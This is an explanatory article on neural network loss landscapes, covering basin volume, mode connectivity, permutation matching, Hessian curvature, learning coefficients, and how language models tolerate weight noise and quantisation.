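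In a simple mathematical model, the effects of width and depth are the other way round. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, in which a network has to recover a table of numbers from partial information. The network estimates the table by multiplying several matrices of weights. Its width is the size of the inner matrices, and its depth is the number of matrices.

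For example, a table might have 1 and 2 in its first row, and 3 and an unknown number in its second. If the second row is a multiple of the first, the unknown number is 6. Mathematicians say such a table has rank one.

Suppose the network has two very wide matrices with random weights. Each entry of their product is the sum of many random terms, so the four entries behave almost like independent draws from the same bell curve. Guess and check keeps the products whose first three entries are close to 1, 2 and 3. These products fit the training data, but their first three entries give no information about the fourth, which is as likely to be negative as positive.

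Now suppose the network multiplies a long chain of random two-by-two matrices. Each multiplication stretches some directions more than others, and over many steps one direction dominates, so the rows of the product end up almost exactly proportional. If the first three entries are close to 1, 2 and 3, the fourth is nearly always close to 6.

Alexander and colleagues prove general results for both plain matrix products and networks with nonlinear steps between the matrices. As width grows, guess and check falls to chance, while gradient descent still generalises. As depth grows, guess and check approaches perfect generalisation. Their experiments agree with the theory. They describe the width result as the first proof, in a standard model, that guess and check is worse than gradient descent.

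Depth helps in this model because it favours tables of low rank, and the table to be recovered has low rank. In the two-by-two example, if the missing number were −5, a deep network would still nearly always give about 6. In Peleg and Hein's image experiments, extra layers made random networks compute more complicated functions that fit the task less well. This contrast suggests that extra width or depth helps guessing only when it makes random functions more like the target.

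### Why more data makes good settings typical

The basin measurements can help explain why typical settings improve with more data. Fan and colleagues divide the usual explanation of generalisation into two claims: that gradient descent tends to find large basins, and that large basins generalise well because their networks still work when the weights change a little. As the second section described, networks trained on many images had smaller basins than networks trained on few, when measured on the small training set, but did far better on new images. This supports the first claim and contradicts the claim that larger basins are always better.

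Fan and colleagues measured how the basins changed as they added training images. Nearly all of them shrank, because each new image rules out some changes to the weights that were harmless before. But the basins of poor networks shrank faster. Suppose that, on a small training set, a mediocre network has a basin of volume $10^{-50}$ and a good one has a basin of $10^{-80}$. Training would nearly always find the mediocre one. If more data shrinks the basins to $10^{-200}$ and $10^{-120}$ respectively, the good network's basin becomes by far the larger. These numbers are invented, but Fan and colleagues infer the same order of events from their measurements.

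This would also explain why networks trained on small datasets don't generalise better than they do. Some settings that fit a small dataset generalise very well, but more numerous and much larger regions of worse settings surround them.

For MNIST, CIFAR-10 and some other image tasks, the volume fell roughly as a power of the number of images, over a thousandfold range of dataset sizes. Separating two interleaved spirals and doing modular arithmetic fit this pattern less well. On these tasks, the basins found by training were sometimes smaller than those of networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be so many of these small basins that together they still hold most of the volume. They can't check this with their method, because it measures one basin at a time.

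The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the estimates come from 500 random directions around each network and so miss most of a basin's volume. More fundamentally, Fan and colleagues measured only networks found by training, so they couldn't compare those basins with the basins of good or bad networks that no training run had found.

### Is it only simplicity bias again?

Pakman and colleagues regard the hypothesis they tested as a consequence of simplicity bias. They object that using it to explain generalisation would then come close to saying that networks generalise because most of them generalise.

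They add that a training set alone doesn't determine which settings generalise. For any network that fits the training images, we can imagine a task with the same training images where the network's answers on new images, however strange, are all correct. So asking whether the settings that generalise fill most of the volume only makes sense once someone has chosen the new data. Simplicity bias doesn't depend on that choice, only on the architecture and on how one draws the weights.

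The objection is right about guessed networks. If we know how often random weights compute each function, and which function is correct, we can work out how well guess and check will do, so volume adds nothing to the explanation.

But the hypothesis is also about training, and that part doesn't follow from simplicity bias. Even if random weights strongly favour simple functions, SGD could favour them more, or pick better ones among those that are equally simple. In the experiment with zeros and sevens, for example, guessed networks got 82.8% of new images right, far above the 50% expected from coin tosses, so the architecture must have helped. SGD with proper starting weights reached 96.3% with the same architecture. The architecture and SGD can both have a bias, and the useful question is how much each contributes on a given task.

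### What nobody has tested on large language models

None of these experiments comes close to the size of a modern language model. Guess and check becomes impractical at a few dozen images, and Wang–Landau sampling took weeks with 600 images. The Gaussian process calculation can handle thousands of examples, but only by assuming that the network is infinitely wide.

The hypothesis also doesn't fit language models as defined, because it concerns settings that make no training errors, and a language model never predicts all of its training text correctly. One would have to choose a threshold for the training loss and compare the settings below it. With a huge amount of varied training text, most of those settings would probably also do well on new text of the same kind, because few could fit it all by accident. It is harder to predict how they would behave on inputs unlike anything in the training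 text. The image experiments provide little evidence about that, because their test images came from the same collections as their training images.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest a test that requires no guessing. For a given trained network, they would estimate the probability, under the initialisation distribution, of the region of starting weights that train to the same behaviour. This is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces that behaviour. Comparing it with the local volume around the trained network would show whether SGD finds some behaviours more often than their volume predicts. They think the probability could be estimated by calculating how small changes to the starting weights alter the final ones. For a language model, both quantities would be extremely small, and estimates of local volume are not yet accurate enough to compare them.

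## Are working settings isolated or connected?

The same working fraction could consist of scattered points or of one region that stretches across weight space. Guess and check takes equally long either way, because its success depends only on the total volume of working settings. But SGD and most other search methods make small changes to a setting. If the working settings are connected, such a method can reach one and move on to better ones without passing through bad ones. If failures surround each working setting, small changes lead from one failure to another, and the search may get stuck.

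### Why most solutions of the binary perceptron are isolated

The theory is most precise for the binary perceptron, the single unit with weights of ±1 from the third section, when it learns random labels. The distance between two settings is the number of weights in which they differ, and neighbours differ in one weight.

Huang and Kabashima (2014), in *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses*, calculated how many other solutions lie at each distance from a typical solution. They found none within a certain fixed share of the weights, and this share grows with the load, which is the number of examples per weight. Their result was a prediction because they used the replica method, but Gong and Li proved that typical solutions are isolated at every load. In a perceptron with $N$ weights, all but a fraction $e^{-c\sqrt N}$ of the solutions have no other solution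 within $\delta N$ flips, where $c$ and $\delta$ are positive numbers that depend on the load.

Solutions are isolated because they always get some examples only just right. Suppose a perceptron with 1,001 weights has to classify 400 examples, and all weights and inputs are ±1. The weighted sum for each example is then an odd number, and flipping one weight changes it by 2. An example is a close call if its sum is only 1 away from zero, on the correct side. The sums of a typical solution roughly follow half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 32, so about 5% of the examples, or 20, are close calls. Flipping a weight has about an even chance of making each of these examples wrong, so the chance that it spoils none of them is about $2^{-20}$, or one in a million. With 1,001 weights to try, only about one solution in a thousand has a neighbour that also works. In a perceptron a hundred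 times larger, with 40,000 examples, there are about 200 close calls, and only about one solution in $10^{55}$ has a working neighbour.

Flipping more weights at once doesn't at first make it easier to reach another working setting. If $k$ weights flip, each sum changes by about $2\sqrt k$, so more examples fail as $k$ grows, and the chance that none fail is about $e^{-c\sqrt{Nk}}$. The number of ways to choose the $k$ weights also grows, but Gong and Li show that it is too small to offset the falling chance until $k$ is a sizeable share of $N$.

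### How algorithms find the exceptions

Huang and Kabashima concluded that solutions are hard to find because they are isolated. Yet several simple algorithms quickly find solutions in large perceptrons at loads of up to about 0.7, not far below the capacity of 0.833. Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, found that the solutions these algorithms find are not typical. They started from one of these solutions and flipped one weight at a time, always moving to another solution. These walks covered distances proportional to $N$, which would be impossible from an isolated solution.

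Baldassi and colleagues then changed the replica calculation to give more weight to solutions with many others nearby. The usual calculation counts every solution equally, so it misses any dense clusters among the isolated majority. The new one predicted dense clusters at every load below the capacity. Near the centre of a cluster, almost every setting is a solution. The calculation's results change qualitatively at a load of about 0.77, where Baldassi and colleagues suspect the clusters break apart. The best algorithms they list stop working at loads between 0.69 and 0.75.

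Such clusters can exist because some solutions have no close calls. If a solution has none, flipping any one of its 1,001 weights gives another solution. In the example above, only about one solution in a billion has no close calls, but there are well over $10^{150}$ solutions in total, so the number without close calls is still enormous.

Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved part of this picture. They showed that nearly all solutions with a comfortable margin on every example belong to clusters whose diameter is proportional to $N$. They also studied a symmetric version of the problem, in which the weighted sum for each example must be close to zero instead of having a particular sign. When there are few enough examples per weight, this version has a cluster that stretches all the way across the space, and flipping one weight at a time connects its members. The original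 perceptron has a similar cluster that stretches almost all the way.

They also gave an algorithm that reaches this cluster in a time proportional to $N^2$. For the symmetric version, it works as follows:

1. Give most of the weights arbitrary values.
2. Find the examples whose sums are furthest from zero.
3. Set the next block of weights by majority vote, so that each weight pushes as many of those sums as possible back towards zero.
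4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fewer examples each time, until all the weights have values.

Nearly all solutions can be isolated even when algorithms find ones that aren't, because an algorithm isn't equally likely to find every solution. Gong and Li consider a broad class of methods, those whose answers change little when the data change slightly. They use an earlier theorem to show that if the inputs follow a bell curve, any solution such a method reliably finds is almost certainly one of the rare ones with others nearby. It is still unknown whether efficient algorithms fail at exactly the load where the large clusters disappear.

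Baldassi and colleagues also found that solutions in dense regions generalise better to new examples than typical solutions when the labels come from another perceptron. They found a similar pattern in a network with several layers of ±1 weights, trained on MNIST. Training reached a large connected cluster, and the networks generalised less well as a random walk moved away from the starting solution.

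### Continuous weights and the swapping of units

Most solutions stay isolated if the weights can take a few more values than two, according to *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016). But if the weights of a perceptron can take any value, its solutions form a single connected region. Suppose $w$ and $w'$ both give the right sign on an example $x$. A fraction $t$ of the way along the straight line between them, the weighted sum is

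$$(1-t)\, w\cdot x + t\, w' \cdot x.$$

This is a weighted average of two numbers with the same sign, so it has that sign too. The same is true for every example, so every point on the line between two solutions is also a solution. This means the set of solutions is convex. The ±1 settings are the corners of a cube, and a convex region can contain many of those corners without containing two that are next to each other.

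Networks with hidden units are not convex. The distance network in the first section has a perfect setting $(1, -1, -1, 1, 1, 1)$, and swapping its two hidden units gives another, $(-1, 1, 1, -1, 1, 1)$. Halfway between them is $(0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1)$, which outputs zero for every input. A fraction $t$ of the way along the line, the output is $|1-2t|\,|x_1-x_2|$, so the loss is

$$\frac{\left(1 - |1-2t|\right)^2}{6}.$$

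The loss rises from 0 to 1/24 a quarter of the way along the path and to 1/6 in the middle, then falls back to 0. The two ends compute the same function, so swapped units are the only cause of this barrier.

A curved path can't avoid the barrier completely. In every perfect setting, the weights into the first unit are a positive multiple of either $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$, and no continuous path gets from one group to the other without leaving both. But a third hidden unit solves the problem. Call the units A, B and C, and let C start with an output weight of zero:

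1. Change C's input weights to match B's. This has no effect on the output, because C is silent.
2. Lower B's output weight from 1 to 0 while raising C's from 0 to 1. The two units compute the same thing, so the total stays the same.
3. Change the input weights of B, which is now silent, to match A's. Then shift A's output weight to B in the same way.
4. Change A's input weights to match C's, and shift C's output weight to A.

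A and B have now traded places, C again has no effect on the output, and the loss stayed at zero throughout. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) uses this argument for a different small network to explain why spare units help connect solutions. A theorem by Şimşek and colleagues generalises this argument. If the smallest network that can reach zero loss has separate solutions that differ only in the order of their units, adding one unit to each layer connects them all.

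Swapping hidden units can also connect working settings. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) studies linear networks, which only multiply matrices. The simplest has one hidden unit and computes $y = w_2w_1x$. If the target is $y = x$, the settings that fit it exactly are those with $w_1w_2 = 1$. They form a curve with two separate branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. In networks with larger square matrices, the settings that fit exactly also form separate pieces, but swapping two hidden units moves a setting from one piece to another.

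### Curved paths between trained networks

There is usually a barrier of high error on the straight line between the weights of two separately trained deep networks. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, starting each from different random weights. The test error reached 90% halfway between two 16-layer networks of the VGG-16 design, which is no better than guessing among the ten classes. The worst errors on the line were 80% and 66% for two residual network designs.

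They then looked for a way around the barrier. The simplest route has two straight segments that meet at a bend $\theta$. If the trained networks are $w_1$ and $w_2$, the route is

$$\phi(t) = \begin{cases} (1-2t)\,w_1 + 2t\,\theta & \text{for } 0 \le t \le \tfrac12,\\ (2-2t)\,\theta + (2t-1)\,w_2 & \text{for } \tfrac12 \le t \le 1. \end{cases}$$

The ends stay fixed, and SGD adjusts the bend. At each step, it picks a random $t$, calculates the gradient of the loss at $\phi(t)$, and moves $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the loss there. This lowers the average loss along the route. One bend was enough to keep the training loss and test error nearly constant. Garipov and colleagues called this "mode connectivity", since low points of the loss are also called modes.

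More than one route can connect the same two networks. Two searches between the same pair of VGG-16 networks found routes whose bends were 29.6 units apart, compared with 50 units between the networks themselves. The networks along a route also differ by more than a rescaling of the same function. Averaging the predictions of several networks usually reduces errors if the networks make different mistakes. In one experiment, averaging the predictions of an end network and one 40% of the way along the route worked as well as averaging those of the two ends.

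Draxler and colleagues independently found such paths using a method from molecular physics. They placed a chain of settings between two trained networks, moved each setting toward lower loss at right angles to the chain, and added more settings wherever the loss rose between neighboring settings. The table shows averages over the paths between ten trained networks of each kind. CIFAR-100 is a harder version of CIFAR-10, with 100 classes.

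| Network and data | Training loss: ends / highest on path | Test error (%): ends / highest on path |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 / 0.638 | 21.4 / 23.6 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 / 0.032 | 8.5 / 8.9 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0.002 / 0.014 | 6.9 / 7.4 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 / 0.298 | 30.3 / 32.4 |

These barriers are low compared with the loss of an untrained network, which is about 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100. But for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, the loss on the path rises to more than six times its value at the ends. That path connects the networks if a loss below 0.02 counts as working, but not if the threshold is 0.01. A better path might connect them at the lower threshold, since the method gives only an upper limit on the true barrier.

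### When training settles on one region

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) studied when error doesn't rise even along the straight line between two trained networks. They trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights, but with the training data in different random orders. For every network they tested except a small one trained on MNIST, the error on the line between the trained copies rose to the level of random guessing.

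The result changed when the researchers trained a single network for a while before copying it. They called two copies linearly connected if the error on the straight line between them rose less than 2 percentage points above the average error of the two ends. On CIFAR-10, a VGG-16 had to complete 1.5% of its training before the split, and a ResNet-20 3%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, two bigger networks needed 16% and 20% when measured by test error. When measured by training error, one needed longer and the other never met the criterion in the range tested.

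Copies that split later also have less time to move apart, which could have explained the result. To test this, Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and gave the copies a full training run after the split, with the step size reset. The barriers were the same. So the first part of training largely determines which linearly connected region these networks end up in, and the order of the later data only affects where in that region they finish.

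### Matching hidden units

Nothing makes two networks that start from different random weights put their hidden units in the same order. Much of the barrier between them might therefore come from swapped units, as in the distance network. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that if a network is wide enough, the hidden units in most solutions that SGD finds can be reordered so that the straight lines between those solutions have no barrier.

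Their evidence was indirect, because they couldn't search through all the orderings. Instead, they took one trained network, shuffled its units at random to make many copies, and measured the barriers between the copies. In tests on more than 3,000 networks of various designs, these barriers resembled those between separately trained networks. We would expect this if separately trained networks differ mainly in the order of their units, but other differences could produce similar barriers. Their proof covers only very wide networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights.

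The formal version of the conjecture is also stronger than the informal one. It requires the reordering of each network to depend only on that network, so a single reordered copy would need straight, barrier-free lines to all the other networks. Any two of those networks would then be connected, without being reordered, by a route with one bend, at that copy. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out this consequence and proposes definitions that better fit the original idea.

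Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, found practical ways to match the units. One method runs both networks on the training data and pairs units that give similar outputs. Another, which uses only the weights, reorders the units in one layer of the second network to make its weights as similar as possible to those of the first, keeping the other layers fixed. It repeats this layer by layer until nothing changes. Each step is an assignment problem, like pairing workers with jobs, which computers can solve quickly. The process takes seconds to minutes, although a ResNet-50 has about $10^{55{,}109}$ possible orderings and finding the best one is generally intractable.

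After matching, the barrier disappeared for networks trained on MNIST and for wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Other cases went less well:

- In ResNets and VGG networks of ordinary width, a barrier remained.
- On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67% but did not remove it.
- Early in training, matching did not give barrier-free lines.
- Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect by a barrier-free line.

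The constructed pair doesn't refute the conjecture, which is only about solutions found by SGD, but it does show that the absence of barriers depends on training as well as architecture. The other failures are harder to interpret. A better ordering might exist, since nobody can check them all, or the networks might differ in ways that reordering can't fix. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that such differences are part of the explanation for narrow networks. Greater width doesn't always help, either. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu found that the barrier left after matching ReLU networks with two layers of weights falls, rises and falls again as width increases.

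### Transformers and language models

Reordering units is not enough to align transformers, the architecture behind language models, because attention also has the matrix symmetries described in the first section. Two trained transformers may therefore compute similar things in different coordinates, a difference that reordering cannot remove.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) accounts for these wider symmetries. It reports the first straight lines with little or no barrier between separately trained vision transformers, and the first between separately trained copies of GPT-2. The method can also align transformers of different widths.

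*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) extends this to image and language models with up to about a billion weights. It learns transformations of both networks that bring them towards a shared line, rather than fitting one network to the other. It concludes that large models can be aligned and connected, and are not isolated points in weight space. It describes the interpolation at this size as meaningful, which doesn't necessarily mean that the barrier is zero. Kimi K3 has about 2,800 times as many weights, and there seems to be no similar test on a model of that size.

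Alignment moves a network in weight space without changing what it computes. If a straight line of working settings joins two networks only after alignment, the original networks may still have a barrier between them. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that straight lines between unaligned networks typically pass through settings that don't work. Still, finding a working line after alignment shows that the two networks differ less than they appear to from their raw weights.

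### How little volume a path needs

A path can connect two regions and add almost nothing to their volume. Suppose two working regions are balls of radius 1 in 30 million dimensions, about as many as Pythia 31M has weights, and they are connected by a corridor 50 units long and 99% as wide as the balls. The corridor's volume is about $10^{-131{,}000}$ times that of either ball. Random guessing would practically never find the corridor, but a method that trains a path can.

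We can't infer from connectivity whether the working fraction is large or small. The perfect settings of the distance network form an infinite connected surface that has no volume. The large cluster in the symmetric binary perceptron stretches across the whole space but contains an exponentially small share of the solutions.

The experiments on deep networks also start from settings that training found. In the binary perceptron, such settings are unrepresentative, because algorithms find the connected exceptions and miss the isolated majority. It is unknown whether this is also true of deep networks. Testing it would require typical settings that fit the data, which are available only for small tasks. Pakman and colleagues counted such settings by accuracy for networks with weights of ±1, but their counts don't show which settings are neighbours.

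## How much can a trained network's weights change before it fails?

Whether a trained network still works after its weights change depends far more on the direction of the change than on its size. Adding a large amount of random noise to a language model's weights can leave its answers unchanged, while a much smaller change in a badly chosen direction makes the model fail.

### Random noise and the worst direction

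Suppose training has brought the weights to a setting $w$, and we change them by a list of small amounts $\delta$. The loss is then roughly

$$L(w+\delta) \approx L(w) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, which is close to zero if training has reached a minimum. $H$ is the Hessian, an $N \times N$ matrix. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the slope along weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ changes.

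Every Hessian has $N$ perpendicular directions along which the loss curves independently. Each has a curvature $\kappa_i$ (an eigenvalue), and moving a distance $d$ along it from a minimum adds $\tfrac12\kappa_i d^2$ to the loss. The full list of curvatures is the spectrum.

Now add independent random noise with standard deviation $s$ to every weight. The product of two different changes averages to zero, and the square of each change averages to $s^2$, so only the diagonal of the Hessian contributes. Its entries add up to the sum of the curvatures, which gives

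$$\text{average cost of noise} \approx \tfrac12 s^2\,(\kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + \dots + \kappa_N).$$

The noise moves the network a distance of about $s\sqrt N$. A step of the same length straight along the steepest direction costs

$$\text{worst-case cost} \approx \tfrac12 s^2 N\,\kappa_{\max}.$$

So the worst step costs more than the random one by a factor equal to the largest curvature divided by the average curvature.

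For the distance network in the first section, we can calculate the curvatures of the loss exactly. At the perfect setting $(1,-1,-1,1,1,1)$, the six curvatures are 3/4, 3/4, 1/12, 1/12, 0 and 0. The two zeros correspond to rescalings of the weights that leave the output unchanged. Noise raises the loss by about $0.83s^2$, and the worst step of equal length raises it by $2.25s^2$, only 2.7 times as much.

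In large networks, curvature can vary far more between directions. For example, a network might have a million weights, with a curvature of 100 in ten directions and 0.001 in all the others. The curvatures add up to about 2,000. Random noise of 0.01 per weight moves the network 10 units and adds 0.1 to the loss, but a step of only 0.045 units in the steepest direction adds the same amount. The formula predicts that moving 10 units in that direction would add 5,000, but it doesn't apply to a step that long.

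### Where the approximation breaks

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Huanran Chen and colleagues trained a model of the GPT-2 design with 127 million weights and measured its loss after adding noise to the weights. Their measurements show how far the formula can be trusted. The last column of the table is not from their paper. It gives the predicted increase in loss, assuming it grows as the square of the noise level and matches their measurement at 0.010.

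| Noise per weight | Measured rise in loss | Rise if the cost grew as the square |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.010 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.015 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.020 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 0.025 | 1.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.030 | 3.03 | 0.72 |

The formula works for noise up to 0.010 and implies that the curvatures add up to about 1,600, an average of 0.000013 per weight. Beyond that noise level, the loss rises much faster, probably because noise in one layer distorts the inputs to every later layer, so the damage compounds.

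The approximation can also fail for tiny steps. If the loss depends on a weight as $w^4$, the curvature at zero is zero, just as it would be if the weight had no effect. If the model has not reached a minimum, the loss also still has a slope. The noise formula omits this slope because its effect averages out over random changes, but a step in a chosen direction can increase the loss by following it.

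### Measuring the curvatures

Researchers have measured the spectra of many trained networks. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, a 2026 paper on how networks can estimate their own uncertainty, summarises the usual pattern: nearly all the curvatures are close to zero, and a few are much larger. The gradients also point mostly along those few high-curvature directions.

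The Hessian of a language model with 160 million weights has about $2.6 \times 10^{16}$ entries, too many to store. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) estimate its spectrum without building the full matrix. They shift all the weights slightly along a random direction $v$, first forwards and then backwards, and calculate the gradient at each point. The difference between the two gradients, divided by the distance between the two points, is approximately $Hv$, the Hessian times $v$. The standard Lanczos algorithm repeats this with new directions and uses the results to make the estimate.

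On Pythia-160M, isolated large curvatures stood out when the shift was between 0.0001 and 0.001, but not when it was 0.00001 or 0.01. Very small shifts magnify rounding errors, and large ones average the curvature over too wide a stretch. Using 30 times as much text made little difference.

Granziol and Juarev also estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion weights, and found directions with large negative curvature. The loss on the test text curves downwards along these directions, so the model was not at a minimum for that text. They call this result only indicative, because they don't know what data OpenAI used for training.

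They also tested a shortcut used by many practical methods, which treat each layer's curvature separately and ignore how changes in different layers interact. For a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, this shortcut gave an average error of 94% in $Hv$. So we can't find out how much change a whole model tolerates by testing its layers one at a time.

### How fast the region shrinks

The local learning coefficient describes the working region without relying on curvature. Let $V(c)$ be the volume of the settings near a trained network whose loss is at most $c$ above its own. As $c$ shrinks towards zero, the volume follows

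$$V(c) \sim c^{\lambda},$$

sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor, and the exponent $\lambda$ is the coefficient. Three networks with two weights each, both limited to the range from −1 to 1, show what it measures:

| Loss | Region with loss below $c$ | Area | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | Disc of radius $\sqrt c$ | $\pi c$ | 1 |
| $w_1^2$ | Strip of width $2\sqrt c$ | $4\sqrt c$ | 1/2 |
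| $w_1^4$ | Strip of width $2c^{1/4}$ | $4c^{1/4}$ | 1/4 |

Making $c$ 10,000 times smaller divides the first area by 10,000, the second by 100 and the third by only 10. When the Hessian has full rank, as in the first case, no curvature is zero and $\lambda$ is always $N/2$. The other two cases are degenerate and have a lower $\lambda$. For the distance network, the two free rescalings reduce $\lambda$ from 3 to 2.

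A lower coefficient means that the weights need less precision. Urdshals and colleagues derive the connection by imagining a grid with spacing $h$ in weight space. Each cell has volume $h^N$, and rounding is harmless if a cell fits inside the working region, which requires roughly $h^N \le c^{\lambda}$. The number of bits needed per weight is therefore about

$$\frac{\lambda}{N}\,\log_2\frac1c.$$

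Making the permitted rise in loss 16 times smaller takes two more bits per weight if $\lambda = N/2$, and half a bit more per weight if $\lambda = N/8$. The argument is informal, because a cell can have less volume than the region and still not fit inside it.

To test this, they rounded the weights in copies of Pythia models from different stages of training more and more coarsely, until the loss rose by 0.5. Both the estimated coefficient and the precision needed increased during training. The relationship between them was almost linear over a large part of training, although the fits left out some of the copies.

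The coefficients in that test were estimated by taking a random walk through the weights near the trained network, with a bias towards low loss, and recording how far the loss rose on average. A number $T$, which works like temperature in physics, sets the strength of the bias. Each direction in which the loss grows as the square of the distance adds $T/2$ to the average rise, each direction in which it grows as the fourth power adds $T/4$, and each direction with no effect on the loss adds nothing. Dividing the average rise by $T$ gives $\lambda$.

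In practice the estimate depends on the settings of the random walk, and nobody knows the true coefficient of a large language model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that the sampling method is hard to calibrate without a true value for comparison. The paper gives a procedure that always finds the exact coefficient, but only for polynomials in two variables.

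Researchers still use the estimates to study language models. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) mentions work that used a refined version of the estimate to track how attention heads take on different roles during training. *Patterning* (2026) uses the coefficient to decide which of several solutions with equal loss is simplest.

### Level scores, then collapse

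Users of a language model care more about whether its answers are right than about its loss. Chen and colleagues therefore added noise to chat models and tested them on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. The safety score is the share of harmful requests that a model handles safely.

As the noise increased, the scores hardly changed at first and then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, the mathematics score stayed at 84% up to noise of 0.0015 per weight. Its coding score fell from 88% without noise to 86% at 0.002, 74% at 0.004, 45% at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Different random directions gave nearly identical curves. Some random changes improve a model on a particular task, which a later section covers.

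The level region is wider in larger models. Among the Qwen2.5 models, it was hardly visible in the one with 0.5 billion weights, and it was nearly twice as wide in the one with 32 billion as in the one with 7 billion. Doubling the width in every direction would remove only 0.3 digits per weight from the odds against guessing the model.

Chen and colleagues also used a statistical test to estimate how many directions behave this way, and they report with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged at noise of 0.01. This appears to conflict with their own table, in which the safety score stays constant only up to 0.001 and the coding score is already zero at 0.006. Their description of the test also mentions a range that ends at 0.003. The scores clearly show a level region, but its exact width is uncertain.

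Moving the weights in the worst direction has a very different effect. Chen and colleagues searched for this direction by running SGD to raise the loss, while keeping the length of the step fixed. In each of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, all the scores collapsed at the smallest distance they tested. Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples can likewise remove its safety training while changing the weights very little.

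Ordinary further training moves the weights less than random noise of 0.003 per weight, which moves Qwen2.5-7B about 251 units. The chat version is only 26 units from the base model it was made from, and a version adapted to longer texts is 152 units from the chat version. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model specialised in mathematics, also works despite being 1,821 units from Qwen2.5-7B, so training can go beyond the edge of the level region in random directions.

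The sharp edge comes partly from how the tests are scored. A chat model that always picks its most probable token gives the same answer whether that token has a probability of 90% or 60%, although the loss on it rises from 0.11 to 0.51. The answer changes only when another token becomes more probable. When Chen and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-7B by the probabilities it gave instead of its final answers, the curve was smooth.

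They argue that thresholds are not the whole explanation, because inside the level region a model often words its answer differently but reaches the same result. This shows that the model tolerates some changed tokens as well as changed probabilities. The position of the edge still depends partly on the test, since a stricter test would put it closer to the trained model.

### Rounding the weights

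Engineers change nearly every weight of a language model when they quantise it, which means rounding the weights to save memory. Developers usually train models with 16 or 32 bits per weight. Quantising to 4 bits leaves each weight only 16 possible values, although each small group of weights usually has its own scaling factor.

The noise formula gives a rough estimate of how much rounding the weights raises the loss. If neighbouring values are $\Delta$ apart, the rounding error lies anywhere between $-\Delta/2$ and $\Delta/2$ and has a variance of $\Delta^2/12$. The loss should therefore rise by about $\Delta^2/24$ times the sum of the curvatures. Removing one bit doubles $\Delta$ and quadruples this increase, so going from 8 bits to 4 multiplies it by about 256. Good methods raise the loss by less than this because they choose the rounding so that errors partly cancel.

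Measurements show the same steep rise. In *Towards Green AI* (2026), most models rounded to 8 bits stayed within 2.5% of their original accuracy, while the results at 4 bits varied with the method and the task. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) tested two small models. They lost less than one percentage point when rounded to 8 bits and had no measurable loss at 6 bits. At 4 bits, the 0.6-billion-weight model lost 14.3 points and the 1.7-billion-weight model lost 5.6.

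Larger models usually tolerate coarse rounding better, but the advantage has limits. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives average scores on eight reasoning tests for a family of small models:

| Number of weights | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 40.1 | 43.5 | 47.5 |
| 350 million | 42.5 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| 600 million | 42.5 | 52.7 | 57.9 |
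| 1 billion | 41.6 | 55.5 | 61.2 |

The largest of these models beats the smallest by 13.7 points when their weights are rounded to 4 bits, but by only 1.5 points at 2 bits. Rounding to 2 bits therefore removes nearly all the benefit of the extra weights.

Better rounding methods can make even 2 bits per weight usable in larger models. *Unfolding the Leech Lattice* (Malandrino, 2026) studies a method that rounds 24 weights together. It replaces their direction with the nearest of about $10^{14}$ points from the Leech lattice, an unusually dense arrangement of points in 24 dimensions, and uses one more bit for their overall size. The method lowered the score of a model with 4 billion weights by 14.7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The drop was smaller for a model with 8 billion weights and smaller still for one with 14 billion. Malandrino warns that three sizes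 are too few to establish a law.

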